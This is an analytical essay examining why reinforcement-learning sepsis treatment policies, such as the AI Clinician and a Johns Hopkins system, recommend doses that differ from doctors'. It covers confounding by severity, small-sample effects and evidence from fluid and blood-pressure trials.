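Suppose the best $w$ gives large positive weights to lactate and recent norepinephrine, a negative weight to blood pressure and almost no weight to potassium. The patient score $w^{\top}x$ then ranks patients roughly by how severe their shock is. The method then finds a second pair of scores uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

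The researchers kept the five patient scores with the strongest correlations and ran k-means on those instead of the original variables. They chose the number of groups using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how well the groups fit the data against how many there are. They settled on 200 groups because adding more brought little improvement.

Doses, deaths and labels affect only the weights. Once the weights are fixed, a patient's state depends on current measurements and past treatment, so the system can assign a new patient to a state without knowing what will happen next.

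Using five scores instead of 48 variables also gives each score more influence. On a common scale, the average squared distance between two random patients drops from 96 to 10. A gap of two standard deviations in the shock score adds 4 to the squared distance, so it is now much more likely to put two patients in different states. The treatment history also helps because it can reveal severity that treatment has masked.

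These states separated patients in septic shock from other patients more cleanly than states clustered without the weighting. Within a state, the vasopressor doses of the two groups were also closer together. Some mixing remained because, for example, unusual patients still go to the nearest state even if most of its members are very different from them.

Because the weights are linear, a single score can't treat both a very high and a very low body temperature as dangerous. Weighting also can't recover a measurement that nobody took. The researchers filled gaps with the patient's last known value or, if there was none, with the population average. This matters for lactate because doctors often measure it late. *Spectral clustering of risk score trajectories stratifies sepsis patients by clinical outcome* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2020) found a median of 11.2 hours between lactate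 measurements in records from 208 American hospitals. In 56% of cases, its risk score crossed the warning threshold for septic shock before anyone had measured lactate. The 2021 study's method would assign such a patient an average lactate value while they were going into shock.

### What the policies recommended

The learned policy recommended more treatment for sicker patients, as doctors do. Its recommendations differed from doctors' choices more for fluids than for vasopressors. But some of the agreement on vasopressors was automatic, because the algorithm can't recommend a drug in a state where no doctor used it.

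Based on its own action values, the system rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actions. The researchers used a rank-sum test to compare the 100 bootstrap values for the doctor's dose with the 100 for the recommended dose. The system rejected the doctor's dose if its values were significantly lower. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold to account for the large number of comparisons.

This test makes the disagreement look more certain than it is. White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that anyone who runs a simulation enough times can make a tiny difference statistically significant. Bootstrap runs have the same weakness, because the researcher chooses how many to do and extra runs add no patients. With 100 values for each dose, the test rejects a doctor's dose if its average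 value is roughly half a standard deviation below that of the recommended dose. If the two values vary independently, the doctor's dose would still have the higher value in more than a third of the resampled databases. With 10,000 runs, the test would reject it for a gap one tenth as large. The 69.9% is therefore weak evidence that doctors often chose a worse dose, and it does not show whether the rejected doses were too high or too low.

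The comparison with a zero-treatment policy is more informative. The researchers estimated the value of giving every patient no vasopressor and the lowest band of fluid, and found no difference from the value of the doctors' own practice. Taken literally, this result means patients would do just as well if doctors stopped giving vasopressors and nearly all fluids, which is very hard to believe for patients in septic shock. Confounding by severity would produce the same result, because the untreated windows come mostly from patients who were doing well.

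Another possible explanation is that the comparison averages over all patients, most of whom were not in shock. If 10% of patients were in shock and withholding treatment raised their mortality from 40% to 70%, mortality in the whole group would rise by only 3 percentage points, and noise in the estimates could hide that increase.

The researchers also mention a problem with their model of the doctors, which picks doses at random in the proportions recorded for each state. Real doctors match the dose to the patient, so their results are probably better than the model estimates. This assumption causes no error in the one-window worked example, however, because the recorded death rates, weighted by the number of patients on each dose, give the doctors' true mortality. The error there is in the estimates for giving everyone the same dose.

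Among the policies the researchers compared, the AI's fluid policy was closest to zero treatment. Yet in septic shock it chose the highest fluid volumes more often than doctors did, which a uniform bias towards less treatment would not produce. Perhaps the shock states mixed sicker and healthier patients little enough for a real benefit of fluid to show. Or the bias there may have favoured more fluid, if doctors limited fluids for patients with failing hearts or kidneys. The study doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right, but the result is a reason not to call the whole policy "biased towards inaction", the researchers' phrase for the effect of mixed states.

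A second version of the system added a reward in each window, equal to the fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. For example, a drop from 30% to 20% added 0.1 points, and a rise of the same size subtracted 0.1. With these intermediate rewards, the average fluid recommendation fell from 485 to 419 mL, and the share of doctors' actions that the system rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. The biggest change was a reduction in fluid for patients without sepsis. The researchers considered this sensible because such patients may no longer need extra fluid.

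The new reward may have introduced its own confounding, though. The model that predicted the risk of death used the same features as the states, including the past 12 hours of treatment. Heavily treated patients die more often, so the model may predict a higher risk for a patient just because they received a large dose. Suppose a litre of fluid leaves a patient's measurements unchanged, but the predicted risk rises from 20% to 25% because the treatment history now includes that litre. The algorithm would then lose 0.05 points for giving it. The lower volumes could be due to this effect or to a sensible reduction in unnecessary fluid.

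### Did the remedy reduce the bias?

The main text of the study compares states built with and without the remedy, but it only reports policies learned from states built with it. To measure the remedy's effect on recommendations, the Johns Hopkins researchers would have had to learn a second policy from the ordinary states and compare the doses the two policies recommend for the same patients. Without that comparison, the claim that the remedy reduced the bias is an inference from two premises, that mixed states cause the bias and that the new states are less mixed.

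The derivation in the previous section supports this argument. But a partial improvement may not help much, because even a state in which only 2% of patients are severely ill could lead to the wrong dose.

The zero-treatment result is a problem for the study because the states used to produce it already included the remedy. If confounding by severity caused the result, much of the bias remained despite the remedy. If something else caused it, such as the small share of patients in shock, the result is weak evidence that the policies had the bias at all.

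The evidence that the new states are less mixed is also partly circular, because the definition of septic shock already includes treatment with fluids and vasopressors. Liu and colleagues therefore call it "a treated state". Suppose two patients have had the same fluids and have the same low blood pressure and high lactate, but a doctor has so far started norepinephrine for only one of them. An algorithm that assigns labels from the records will put that patient in septic shock and leave the other in the milder category, although the two may be equally ill.

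Separating shock patients from the rest therefore partly means separating patients on vasopressors from patients who aren't on them, which necessarily makes the doses within each state more alike. Canonical correlation analysis favors this sorting because $y$ contains both the dose and the shock label, and $x$ contains the recent doses. The circularity is only partial, since the patient scores also depend on blood pressure, lactate and other signs of illness, and a patient about to receive a first dose has no vasopressor history that would predict it. A stricter check would test whether patients in the same state have similar lactate levels, or similar death rates on the same dose. The SOFA score would be less suitable, because its circulatory component rises with the vasopressor dose.

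### Do sicker patients always receive more treatment?

The explanation for the bias assumes that doctors treat sicker patients more heavily. The group's 2020 study suggests that whether they do depends on when treatment is compared. Liu and colleagues calculated each patient's risk score for septic shock over time and aligned the patients' timelines at the moment the score first crossed a warning threshold. They divided the patients into four groups by how the score changed over the next 12 hours.

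| | Highest-risk group | Lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Developed septic shock | 76.5% | 10.4% |
| Died | 43% | 18% |
| Shock patients who had received vasopressors by the warning | 14.3% | 50.7% |
| Shock patients who had received adequate fluids by the warning | 7.8% | 21.3% |

The assumption fits these groups over a whole stay, because everyone who met the definition of septic shock eventually received vasopressors, and far more of the highest-risk group met it. But up to the time of the warning, the shock patients in the highest-risk group had received less treatment.

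Timing may be part of the reason. The typical patient in the highest-risk group crossed the threshold 40 minutes after arriving at the hospital, when doctors had hardly had time to act. The typical patient in the lowest-risk group took eight hours to cross it. Liu and colleagues also think that early treatment kept some patients out of the highest-risk group.

If late arrival or slow recognition explains much of the gap, untreated patients in the first hours may do badly because they were already sicker. An algorithm trained on their data would overestimate the benefit of treatment, the opposite of the usual bias. Later, when the same patients are on high doses and many of them die, treatment would look worse than it is. A single state that mixes early and late windows could contain both distortions. The 12-hour treatment history should help separate those windows, though it can't show how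 long a newly arrived patient was ill at home.

### Similar doses leave less to compare

When patients in a state receive similar doses, they may be similarly sick, which is what the researchers wanted. It may also be that doctors always treat such patients the same way, which leaves no overlap, meaning no similar patients who received different treatments.

Estimates become imprecise well before overlap disappears. An average state in the study has about 1,680 windows. If a fifth of the patients in such a state die and half receive vasopressors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality between treated and untreated patients extends about 4 percentage points either way. If only 2% receive vasopressors, the treated group shrinks to 34 windows and the interval extends about 14 points either way. Real intervals would be wider because several windows can come from the same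 patient.

Statisticians know that adding patient information makes it more plausible that the analyst has accounted for every confounder, but also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding the overlap requirement is. If every patient has at least a 10% chance of receiving each of two treatments, no method can guess the doctor's choice correctly more than 90% of the time. So if a method guesses correctly 98% of the time, some patients had no more than a 2% chance of receiving the other treatment.

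Canonical correlation analysis looks for features that predict the doctor's choice, and the better they predict it, the less the doses vary within the resulting states. This reduced variation doesn't necessarily mean that useful evidence has been lost. D'Amour and colleagues also show that if a summary of the patient captures everything in the records that influenced the treatment, overlap in the summary guarantees overlap in the full records. So if a good summary has poor overlap, the records already lacked overlap, and the extra variation in dose within mixed states had hidden this.

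*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that if a person is certain to receive a treatment, asking how that person would have fared without it may not be meaningful. A patient whose blood pressure has collapsed and whom every doctor would put on norepinephrine is close to such a case. An algorithm can still estimate the value of "no vasopressor" in that patient's state, but the estimate will come from a few exceptions, perhaps patients whom doctors had stopped trying to save.

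Predicting the doctor's choice too well can also increase the bias. Suppose some doctors start norepinephrine early out of habit, whatever the patient's condition. This helps an analyst because similar patients then receive different doses. If the states separate patients by their doctors' habits, the remaining variation in dose within a state is more closely tied to severity missing from the records. In a simple linear model where habit explains half of the variation in dose, adjusting for habit doubles the bias from hidden severity.

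Epidemiologists call variables of this kind *bias amplifiers*. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* cites a comparison of people taking statins with people taking glaucoma drugs. A glaucoma diagnosis strongly predicts which drug a person takes, but has little to do with their risk of death or hip fracture. Adjusting for the diagnosis moved the estimated effect of statins further from what analysts expected based on randomised trials. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the same problem for treatments that change over time, as they do in sepsis.

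The Johns Hopkins features include the past 12 hours of doses, which reflect both the patient's condition and the doctor's habits. Canonical correlation analysis can't separate the two because it gives weight to anything that predicts the next dose. Leaving out the past doses would be a poor solution, since they also show which patients depend on vasopressors. The study did not measure how much of the variation in dosing is due to habit, so it is unclear whether including past doses does more good than harm.

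There may be little useful variation in sepsis care. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models to predict how the severity of a patient's sepsis would change. In their preliminary results, including doctors' actions as an input did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that doctors' actions may vary too little to have a measurable effect on the course of the disease. If so, better states would remove a misleading comparison without providing a reliable one. The result would be the same, however, if doctors' actions varied a good deal but had only small effects on severity over the period the models predicted.

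## Do learned sepsis policies recommend less treatment than doctors give?

Several learned policies recommend less fluid than doctors give. The evidence on vasopressors is mixed, and the AI Clinician, which much of the later work followed, recommended more than doctors gave. Confounding by severity makes high doses look worse than they are, so something else must have raised the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses. Some of the low doses also have causes other than pooling. A dose below the doctors' isn't necessarily too low, so these comparisons show only whether a policy recommends more or less than doctors give.

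### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of the AI Clinician's designers, gave one of the first warnings about low doses in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They applied a standard algorithm to 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using the familiar 4-hour windows and 25 doses. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which the researchers thought made little clinical sense. They explained that most of these patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the records contain poor results for high doses and almost no results for low ones. The algorithm then recommends low doses because the data show few bad outcomes for them.

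The table has a value for every dose, including doses that no doctor gave. Suppose the program starts every value at zero, and 60% of the patients in some state die on the high dose. On the scale from −100 to 100, the high dose ends up with a value of −20. No doctor tried "no treatment" in that state, so its value stays at 0 and the program recommends it. In such a table, an untried dose has a higher value than the usual one whenever more than half the patients die on the usual one. A neural network estimates the value of no treatment by extrapolating from the untreated patients it has seen, most of whom were much healthier.

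The SOFA score itself widens the gap. It rises with the vasopressor dose, so patients who aren't on vasopressors rarely reach the highest scores.

The algorithm would make this error, favouring the untried dose, even if all the patients in the state were equally ill and their severity was fully recorded. Pooling bias, by contrast, arises only when some patients on the low dose are healthier than the rest. A rule against recommending rare doses blocks the first error but not pooling bias. In the worked example, 740 of the 1,000 patients received the low dose, so such a rule would not exclude it.

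The AI Clinician dropped any dose that occurred fewer than five times in a given state. *Trajectory Inspection* reports that in the rebuilt system, the policy gave no treatment if every dose in a state fell below that threshold. "No treatment" in those states is a default set by the programmer rather than something the algorithm learned.

Gottesman and colleagues describe the high-SOFA pattern as a tendency and give no doses or patient numbers, so its size is unknown. Their explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. If a few healthier untreated patients shared a state with the very sick, pooling them would have added to the same error.

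### The dispute over the AI Clinician's doses

In the original evaluation of the AI Clinician, a policy of giving no drugs often scored better than the doctors. To find out why, Jeter, Josef and colleagues built their own version in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They chose 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, so that everyone in the data had needed treatment, and used 1-hour windows instead of 4-hour ones. Mortality in this group was 40%, and the researchers estimated that the best learned policy would have cut it to about 30%.

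Jeter and colleagues then plotted the policy's advice for one patient alongside the patient's blood pressure. Between hours 20 and 35, mean arterial pressure was below the 65 mm Hg target much of the time, and the policy recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors. They concluded that the algorithm had linked treatment with death and so avoided recommending treatment. They blamed both how the system represented patients and how it scored policies.

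Excluding people who never needed a vasopressor should have weakened confounding by severity, because they included many of the healthiest patients, but it wouldn't have removed the bias. Most of the remaining untreated hours come from before a patient went into shock or after the patient recovered, and patients who recover usually survive. A state that mixes recovering patients with patients about to collapse would still make "no treatment" look good.

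Komorowski and colleagues replied that the re-implementation used a small part of their cohort and a different model, and that nobody could judge the AI Clinician from a single "cherry-picked" patient. They also thought the patient's circumstances were unusual, and that the patient perhaps didn't belong in the training data, because the doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. If so, the policy's inaction was closer to what the doctors did than the plot suggests.

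These objections are sound, and an experiment by Gottesman and colleagues strengthens the first. They sorted patients into 100 states by k-means, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The later policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. When they used 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Choosing at random among the 25 doses would give 4%. If running the same algorithm again on the same data can change its recommendations this much, a version with different patients and shorter windows could hardly match the AI Clinician on every dose.

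The same instability limits what the AI Clinician's own doses can prove, since they come from one clustering out of 500. (Exact agreement on one of 25 doses is a strict test. Two policies could fail it most of the time and still lean the same way on average.)

Komorowski and colleagues argued that if a bias towards untreated, healthier patients were prominent, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend giving nothing. Their main evidence was the average doses. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave, and its choices were further from zero treatment than the doctors' were.

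That rules out a bias strong enough to push the recommended dose below the doctors' in every state, but not one that does so among the sickest patients. Suppose 90% of windows come from mildly ill patients, to whom doctors give an average of 0.02 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, and 10% from patients in shock, to whom they give 0.40. The doctors' overall average is 0.058. A policy that gave everyone 0.10 would have a much higher average, yet it would cut the dose for patients in shock by three quarters. An average over all windows mostly describes patients who aren't in shock, and the reply doesn't break the doses down by severity.

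### Why would a policy recommend more vasopressor?

*Trajectory Inspection* describes a method of the same name for catching advice that looks wrong to a doctor. The researchers searched their version of the AI Clinician, built on 20,090 admissions, for states where it recommended a dose that was both rare and more aggressive than usual practice. They then picked a patient who had been in such a state, used the model to simulate what would happen if its advice were followed, and compared the simulations with the patient's medical notes.

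One of these states occurred 632 times in the training data. Its typical measurements were nearly normal apart from a mildly raised white cell count. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor and about 30 mL of fluid, which is enough to keep an intravenous line open. They made this choice 161 times. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, a combination doctors had given six times.

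The patient whose notes the researchers read was recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Doctors had already reduced or stopped the fluids and vasopressors, and signs of fluid in the lungs had appeared. The doctors then gave drugs to remove fluid, and the patient went home in good condition. The policy would have restarted both treatments, which would probably have made the fluid in the lungs worse.

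*Trajectory Inspection* then looked at the 100 states where doctors least often gave the recommended dose. In 99 of them, doctors usually gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of the range that doctors used. These states accounted for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data. But the researchers selected them because the advice was unusual, so the figures don't describe the whole policy.

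The simulations suggest that the preference went further. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still on a vasopressor in their last window, compared with 4.9% of real patients who left and survived. Doctors normally wean patients off the drug and then observe them before discharging them from intensive care. The gap arose partly because the data stopped after 20 windows, and the model treated every patient still in intensive care at that point as if the stay had ended. Some of those patients were on vasopressors and later survived, which gave the model false examples of successful discharge on the drug.

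### How rare doses win

The researchers attributed the high doses mainly to small samples. In the bypass patient's state, all six patients who received the recommended dose survived. Of the 161 who received the usual dose, 148 survived and 13 died. If we ignore later windows, the rare dose has a value of 100 and the usual dose a value of 84, and the algorithm doesn't account for how many patients each value is based on.

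Six survivors are very weak evidence. If mortality on the rare dose were 8%, as it is on the usual dose, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. If the rare dose raised mortality to 20%, all six would still survive 26% of the time.

The algorithm makes up to 24 such comparisons in every state. Suppose that ten rare doses each raise mortality to 20%, and that doctors gave each of them to six patients. There is a 95% chance that all six patients survived on at least one of these doses. The algorithm will then recommend that dose, although it more than doubles the risk of death. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually one that chance has inflated. Estimates that chance has lowered don't offset this error, because the algorithm never picks those doses.

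The AI Clinician's minimum of five occurrences did little to prevent it from recommending rare doses. In the 100 states from *Trajectory Inspection*, the recommended dose occurred 6.4 times on average, while the doctors' usual choice occurred 154.5 times.

This process favours rare doses, whether high or low. In states where doctors usually give no vasopressor, most of the rare doses include one. Of the 24 alternatives to a dose without a vasopressor, 20 include one and 10 include a large amount. A policy that picked among these alternatives at random would recommend a vasopressor in about 83% of such states and a large dose in about 42%. The actual figures, 87% and 49%, are not much higher. The comparison is rough, because doctors hadn't given all 25 doses five times in every state, but it suggests that chance had a large influence on the policy's choices in these states.

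More records of the same kind would fix this error but not pooling bias. If 600 patients instead of six had received the rare dose, a treatment with 20% mortality would have almost no chance of looking better than one with 8%.

### Other reasons for high doses

Long time windows may also raise the vasopressor dose that a policy recommends. Jeter and colleagues note that a patient's blood pressure can plunge, prompt the doctor to start a vasopressor, and recover, all within four hours. The summary of that window can then show normal blood pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and the algorithm may learn that vasopressors suit patients with normal pressure. The re-implementation's one-hour windows should reduce this effect, which could be one reason it recommended no treatment for its displayed patient while the AI Clinician tended to recommend more vasopressor.

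Shorter windows may be better in any case. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best overall performance and stability from policies with 1-hour and 2-hour windows. That result is about how well the policies scored and doesn't establish that 4-hour windows raise doses.

Pooling itself can raise the recommended dose if the state mixes patients who differ in something other than the severity of their sepsis. After heart surgery, many patients need a vasopressor for a short time and then recover well. If they share a state with patients who have a worse outlook and aren't on the drug, vasopressors will look protective. *Trajectory Inspection* notes that the rebuilt model may have had too little information about why the bypass patient was in intensive care. This could therefore have happened there, but nobody has tested it.

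The treatments an algorithm can choose from also affect how often it recommends each one. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an algorithm that could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. They concluded that it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could offer. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to the options. Ventilated patients are sicker than most, so confounding by severity should have made ventilation look harmful, but the lack of other treatments had a stronger effect.

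### Fluids

The results for fluids are more consistent. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and the Johns Hopkins policy tended to recommend little fluid except in septic shock. Pérez-Roig and colleagues (2026) built a newer policy from 36,872 stays in MIMIC-IV, sorted into 1,000 states, and it also tends to recommend less fluid.

The newer policy was learned from more stays per state than the AI Clinician was, so chance should be a less likely explanation. But the two results aren't independent, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital. If doctors there gave more fluid to patients who looked worse in ways the databases don't record, policies learned from either one would have the same bias.

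Learned policies may recommend less fluid but more vasopressor than doctors give because the usual doses of the two differ. Doctors often give at least a little fluid, even if only to keep a line open, so rare doses can be higher or lower than the usual one and the winner's curse has no fixed direction. The usual vasopressor dose is often zero, so rare doses can only be higher. The effect of confounding by severity could therefore be clearer in the fluid results. So could the effect of real harm from excess fluid, which would lead even an unbiased algorithm to recommend less.

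### Policies without discrete states

If sorting patients into states were the main cause of low doses, a system that uses patients' measurements directly should be much less likely to recommend them. Recent work has partly tested this.

*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the records of 36,930 intensive care patients from eight hospitals to predict the next event in a hospital stay, much as a language model predicts the next word. To see how the model responded to treatment, the researchers added vasopressor entries to the records of patients with SOFA scores of 6 or more and simulated the next 24 hours. Predicted mortality was 49% with one added entry, 73% with ten and 52% with twenty.

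Confounding by severity would produce the rise, because in real records a long run of vasopressor entries identifies a very sick patient. Some real harm from the drug could also have contributed. Neither explains the later fall, though the model's predictions may be unreliable for patients with so many added entries. The model still associated more vasopressor with more deaths over much of the range, even though it did not use discrete states.

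The same study also reports a result for corticosteroids, which can be checked against randomised trials. Pickard's team cites a review of these trials that concluded steroids probably reduce deaths in sepsis. A Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, recommended fewer steroids than doctors gave, even though it learned from the sequence model's summaries of patients rather than from clusters. When Pickard and colleagues used the sequence model to simulate several treatments and chose the one with the lowest predicted mortality, this method recommended more steroids than doctors gave. Both methods started from the same records, so the direction of any error depended on how the system used them.

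Ren and Liao found that a model that imitates doctors' dosing and has no discrete states recommended low doses. They raised each patient's recorded lactate step by step and left everything else unchanged. Doctors normally see rising lactate as a reason to give more support, but the model's combined dose of fluid and vasopressor fell by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme lactate levels. On MIMIC-IV, the model recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

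The researchers attribute this to comfort care, since the model learned from doctors who stop vasopressors when a patient is dying. This is plausible, but the records don't show which patients had moved to comfort care. The test also creates unusual patients by raising lactate without changing the doses doctors had already given. If a patient has very high lactate and has received little treatment, the doctors may have decided to limit treatment, or the patient may have liver failure, which can raise lactate without shock.

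Pooling bias can't explain this result in the usual way, because the imitating model learns to predict what doctors did. The algorithm in the worked example recommends less treatment because it estimates that treatment lowers survival. Ren and Liao also tested a second model, which does estimate action values but isn't given past doses. Its combined dose rose by about 10% as lactate increased. Its training gave extra weight to windows in which doctors had treated the patient, so the training, as well as the missing doses, may have contributed to the rise.

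Other recent policies recommend more treatment for sicker patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to propose doses that doctors might choose. A separate model estimates the value of eight proposals and picks among them. The researchers examined the first three decisions for each of 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training. The policy mostly started vasopressors in patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, and rarely in stable ones. It started fluids often at every level of severity, and more often as lactate rose.

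This looks much better than giving the sickest patients minimal treatment, but it is partly a result of the design. Every candidate dose comes from a model that imitates doctors, so the policy can't move far from ordinary practice even if its value estimates are biased. The results also don't compare the policy's doses with doctors' doses at each level of severity, and a policy could give sicker patients more than healthier ones but still less than doctors do. The policy isn't always sparing with fluid, either. In an example that Pei and colleagues use to show how a doctor might review its advice, it recommends the highest fluid level for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid.

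*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared three methods, all of which recommended more vasopressor as blood pressure fell. One method, BCQ, favours actions similar to those in the records, and its recommendations were systematically more conservative than doctors' decisions.

### Which patterns can pooling explain?

| Policy | Vasopressor | Fluid |
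|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | Minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores | Minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores |
| Jeter and colleagues | None for one patient with low blood pressure | None for the same patient |
| AI Clinician | More than doctors on average | Less than doctors on average |
| AI Clinician as rebuilt in *Trajectory Inspection* | Advised in 87 of the 100 states with the rarest recommendations | Much more than usual in the bypass patient's state |
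| Johns Hopkins | Closer to doctors' choices than for fluid | Nearest to zero treatment, but more of the highest volumes in septic shock |
| Pérez-Roig and colleagues | – | Favours less |

Pooling sicker and healthier patients is the explanation that best fits the lower fluid doses in learned policies. It would lower the recommended dose in any database where doctors gave more fluid to sicker patients. But the doses alone aren't enough to tell whether the policies are biased in this way or doctors really do give too much fluid.

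Pooling sicker and healthier patients can't explain the extra vasopressor, at least when the patients in a state differ only in severity and doctors treat the sicker ones more. Small samples are the best-supported cause, and long time windows and surgical patients may also contribute. The lack of untreated patients is enough to explain the minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores. The advice for the single patient from Jeter's team can't be traced to any one cause, because it could have come from a missing short-term reward for keeping blood pressure up, a poor state representation or an unrecorded decision by the doctors.

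Among mildly ill patients, confounding by severity pushes the recommended vasopressor dose down, while the winner's curse pushes it up because high doses are rare in this group. Among the sickest patients, nearly all of whom receive vasopressors, low doses are the rare ones, so both effects push the dose down. A policy could therefore give too much to patients who need little and too little to patients in shock, even if its average dose were higher than the doctors'. The published averages don't show whether the AI Clinician did this, because they don't separate its doses by severity.

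## When is less treatment too little?

A policy that gives less fluid than doctors do may under-treat patients, or it may correct for doctors giving too much. It is hard to tell which from observational records, and studies based on them disagree. According to *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU*, a growing number of these studies suggest that large volumes are harmful, but do not convincingly control for the fact that doctors choose who receives them. By contrast, the current guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), cites an analysis in which patients who did not receive 30 mL/kg within three hours were more likely to die.

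Randomised trials are more reliable here, because assigning treatment by chance removes confounding by severity even where nobody recorded how ill the patients were.

### Trials of less fluid

Three large trials have compared less fluid with more in septic shock or sepsis with low blood pressure. CLASSIC (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock*) enrolled intensive care patients within 12 hours of the onset of shock and restricted fluid for the rest of their stay. CLOVERS (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023, *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*) ran at 60 American centres. It enrolled patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid, and it controlled their treatment for 24 hours. The newest trial, ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), ran at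 51 sites in three countries. Its patients arrived at emergency departments in septic shock and received either early vasopressors with little fluid or more fluid with later vasopressors.

| Trial | Patients | Median fluid after assignment (less v. more) | Received vasopressors | Deaths by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | 1.8 v. 3.8 L | – | 42.3% v. 42.1% |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | 1.3 v. 3.4 L in 24 hours | 59% v. 37% | 14.0% v. 14.9% (before discharge home) |
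| ARISE FLUIDS | 963 analysed | 1.1 v. 2.2 L in 24 hours | 86.5% v. 67.6% | 16.4% v. 14.4% |

None of the three trials found a clear difference in mortality. In ARISE FLUIDS, the main outcome was days alive and out of hospital, and the median was 76 in both groups. So giving a litre or two less than doctors do on the first day doesn't by itself mean that a policy under-treats patients. It might even spare some of them harm. Doctors in ARISE FLUIDS reported fluid in the lungs in 5.0% of the patients who got more fluid and 0.6% of the others, but they knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have influenced their reports.

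One approach could still be safer than the other. In CLOVERS, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving less fluid runs from 4.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2.6 more. The interval in ARISE FLUIDS is wider, from about 2 fewer to 8 more. *Lower vs Higher Fluid Volumes in Adult Patients With Sepsis*, a review that pooled the earlier trials, concluded that lower volumes probably make little or no difference to mortality but could not exclude a benefit or a harm.

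Even patients in the restrictive groups received a fair amount of fluid. Patients in CLASSIC had already received about 3 litres before they entered the trial, which McMullan and Silversides think may have cancelled out any benefit of restriction. In CLOVERS, the restrictive group received a median of 3.3 litres in total, including fluid given before enrolment. In both CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS, the group assigned to less fluid received a median of 500 mL in the first six hours, or roughly 330 mL per four-hour window. That is the fourth of five fluid levels on the AI Clinician's scale. A policy that recommends the lowest one or two levels for patients in early shock would give them much less fluid than any of these trials tested.

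The guideline's suggestion of at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours is based on observational studies, as Prescott and colleagues acknowledge, which are weaker evidence than the trials. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg, so a policy that gave 20 mL/kg would follow the European guideline but fall short of the other. Prescott's panel replies that most patients with low blood pressure and poor blood flow benefit from at least 30 mL/kg, and that harm generally appears at much larger volumes, such as those above 50 mL/kg.

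ARISE FLUIDS, published three months after the guideline, bears on this dispute because it enrolled patients before they had received the full 30 mL/kg. The median volumes received by some three hours after arrival add up to about 20 mL/kg in the early-vasopressor group and about 28 in the other group. Outcomes were not detectably worse with the smaller volume, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference in mortality. EVIS, a British trial of early vasopressors, should add evidence but has not yet reported results. EVIS's organisers cut the enrolment target from 3,286 patients to about 1,000 and moved the main completion date to November 2026, according to *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis* on the registry tracker DataLookout.

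### Trials of lower blood pressure targets

For vasopressors, the closest equivalent is a trial of blood pressure targets, because a lower target usually means a lower dose. The 65 trial compared a target of 60–65 mm Hg with usual care in patients aged 65 or older whose blood vessels had relaxed, as they do in septic shock. Prescott and colleagues report that among 2,463 patients, those with the lower target received less vasopressor for a shorter time, and 41.0% died within 90 days, compared with 43.8% under usual care. A later trial of 518 older patients found higher mortality with a target of 80–85 mm Hg than with 65–70. The guideline now suggests an initial target of 60–65 for patients aged 65 or older and keeps the target of 65 for younger adults.

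Some doctors therefore probably give older patients more vasopressor than they need, and a policy that recommended less could be right. But the lower-target group in the 65 trial had an average pressure of 67 mm Hg, compared with 73 under usual care. The trial supports letting pressure fall from the low seventies to the high sixties, but not leaving a patient at 50.

### A learned rule that recommends more

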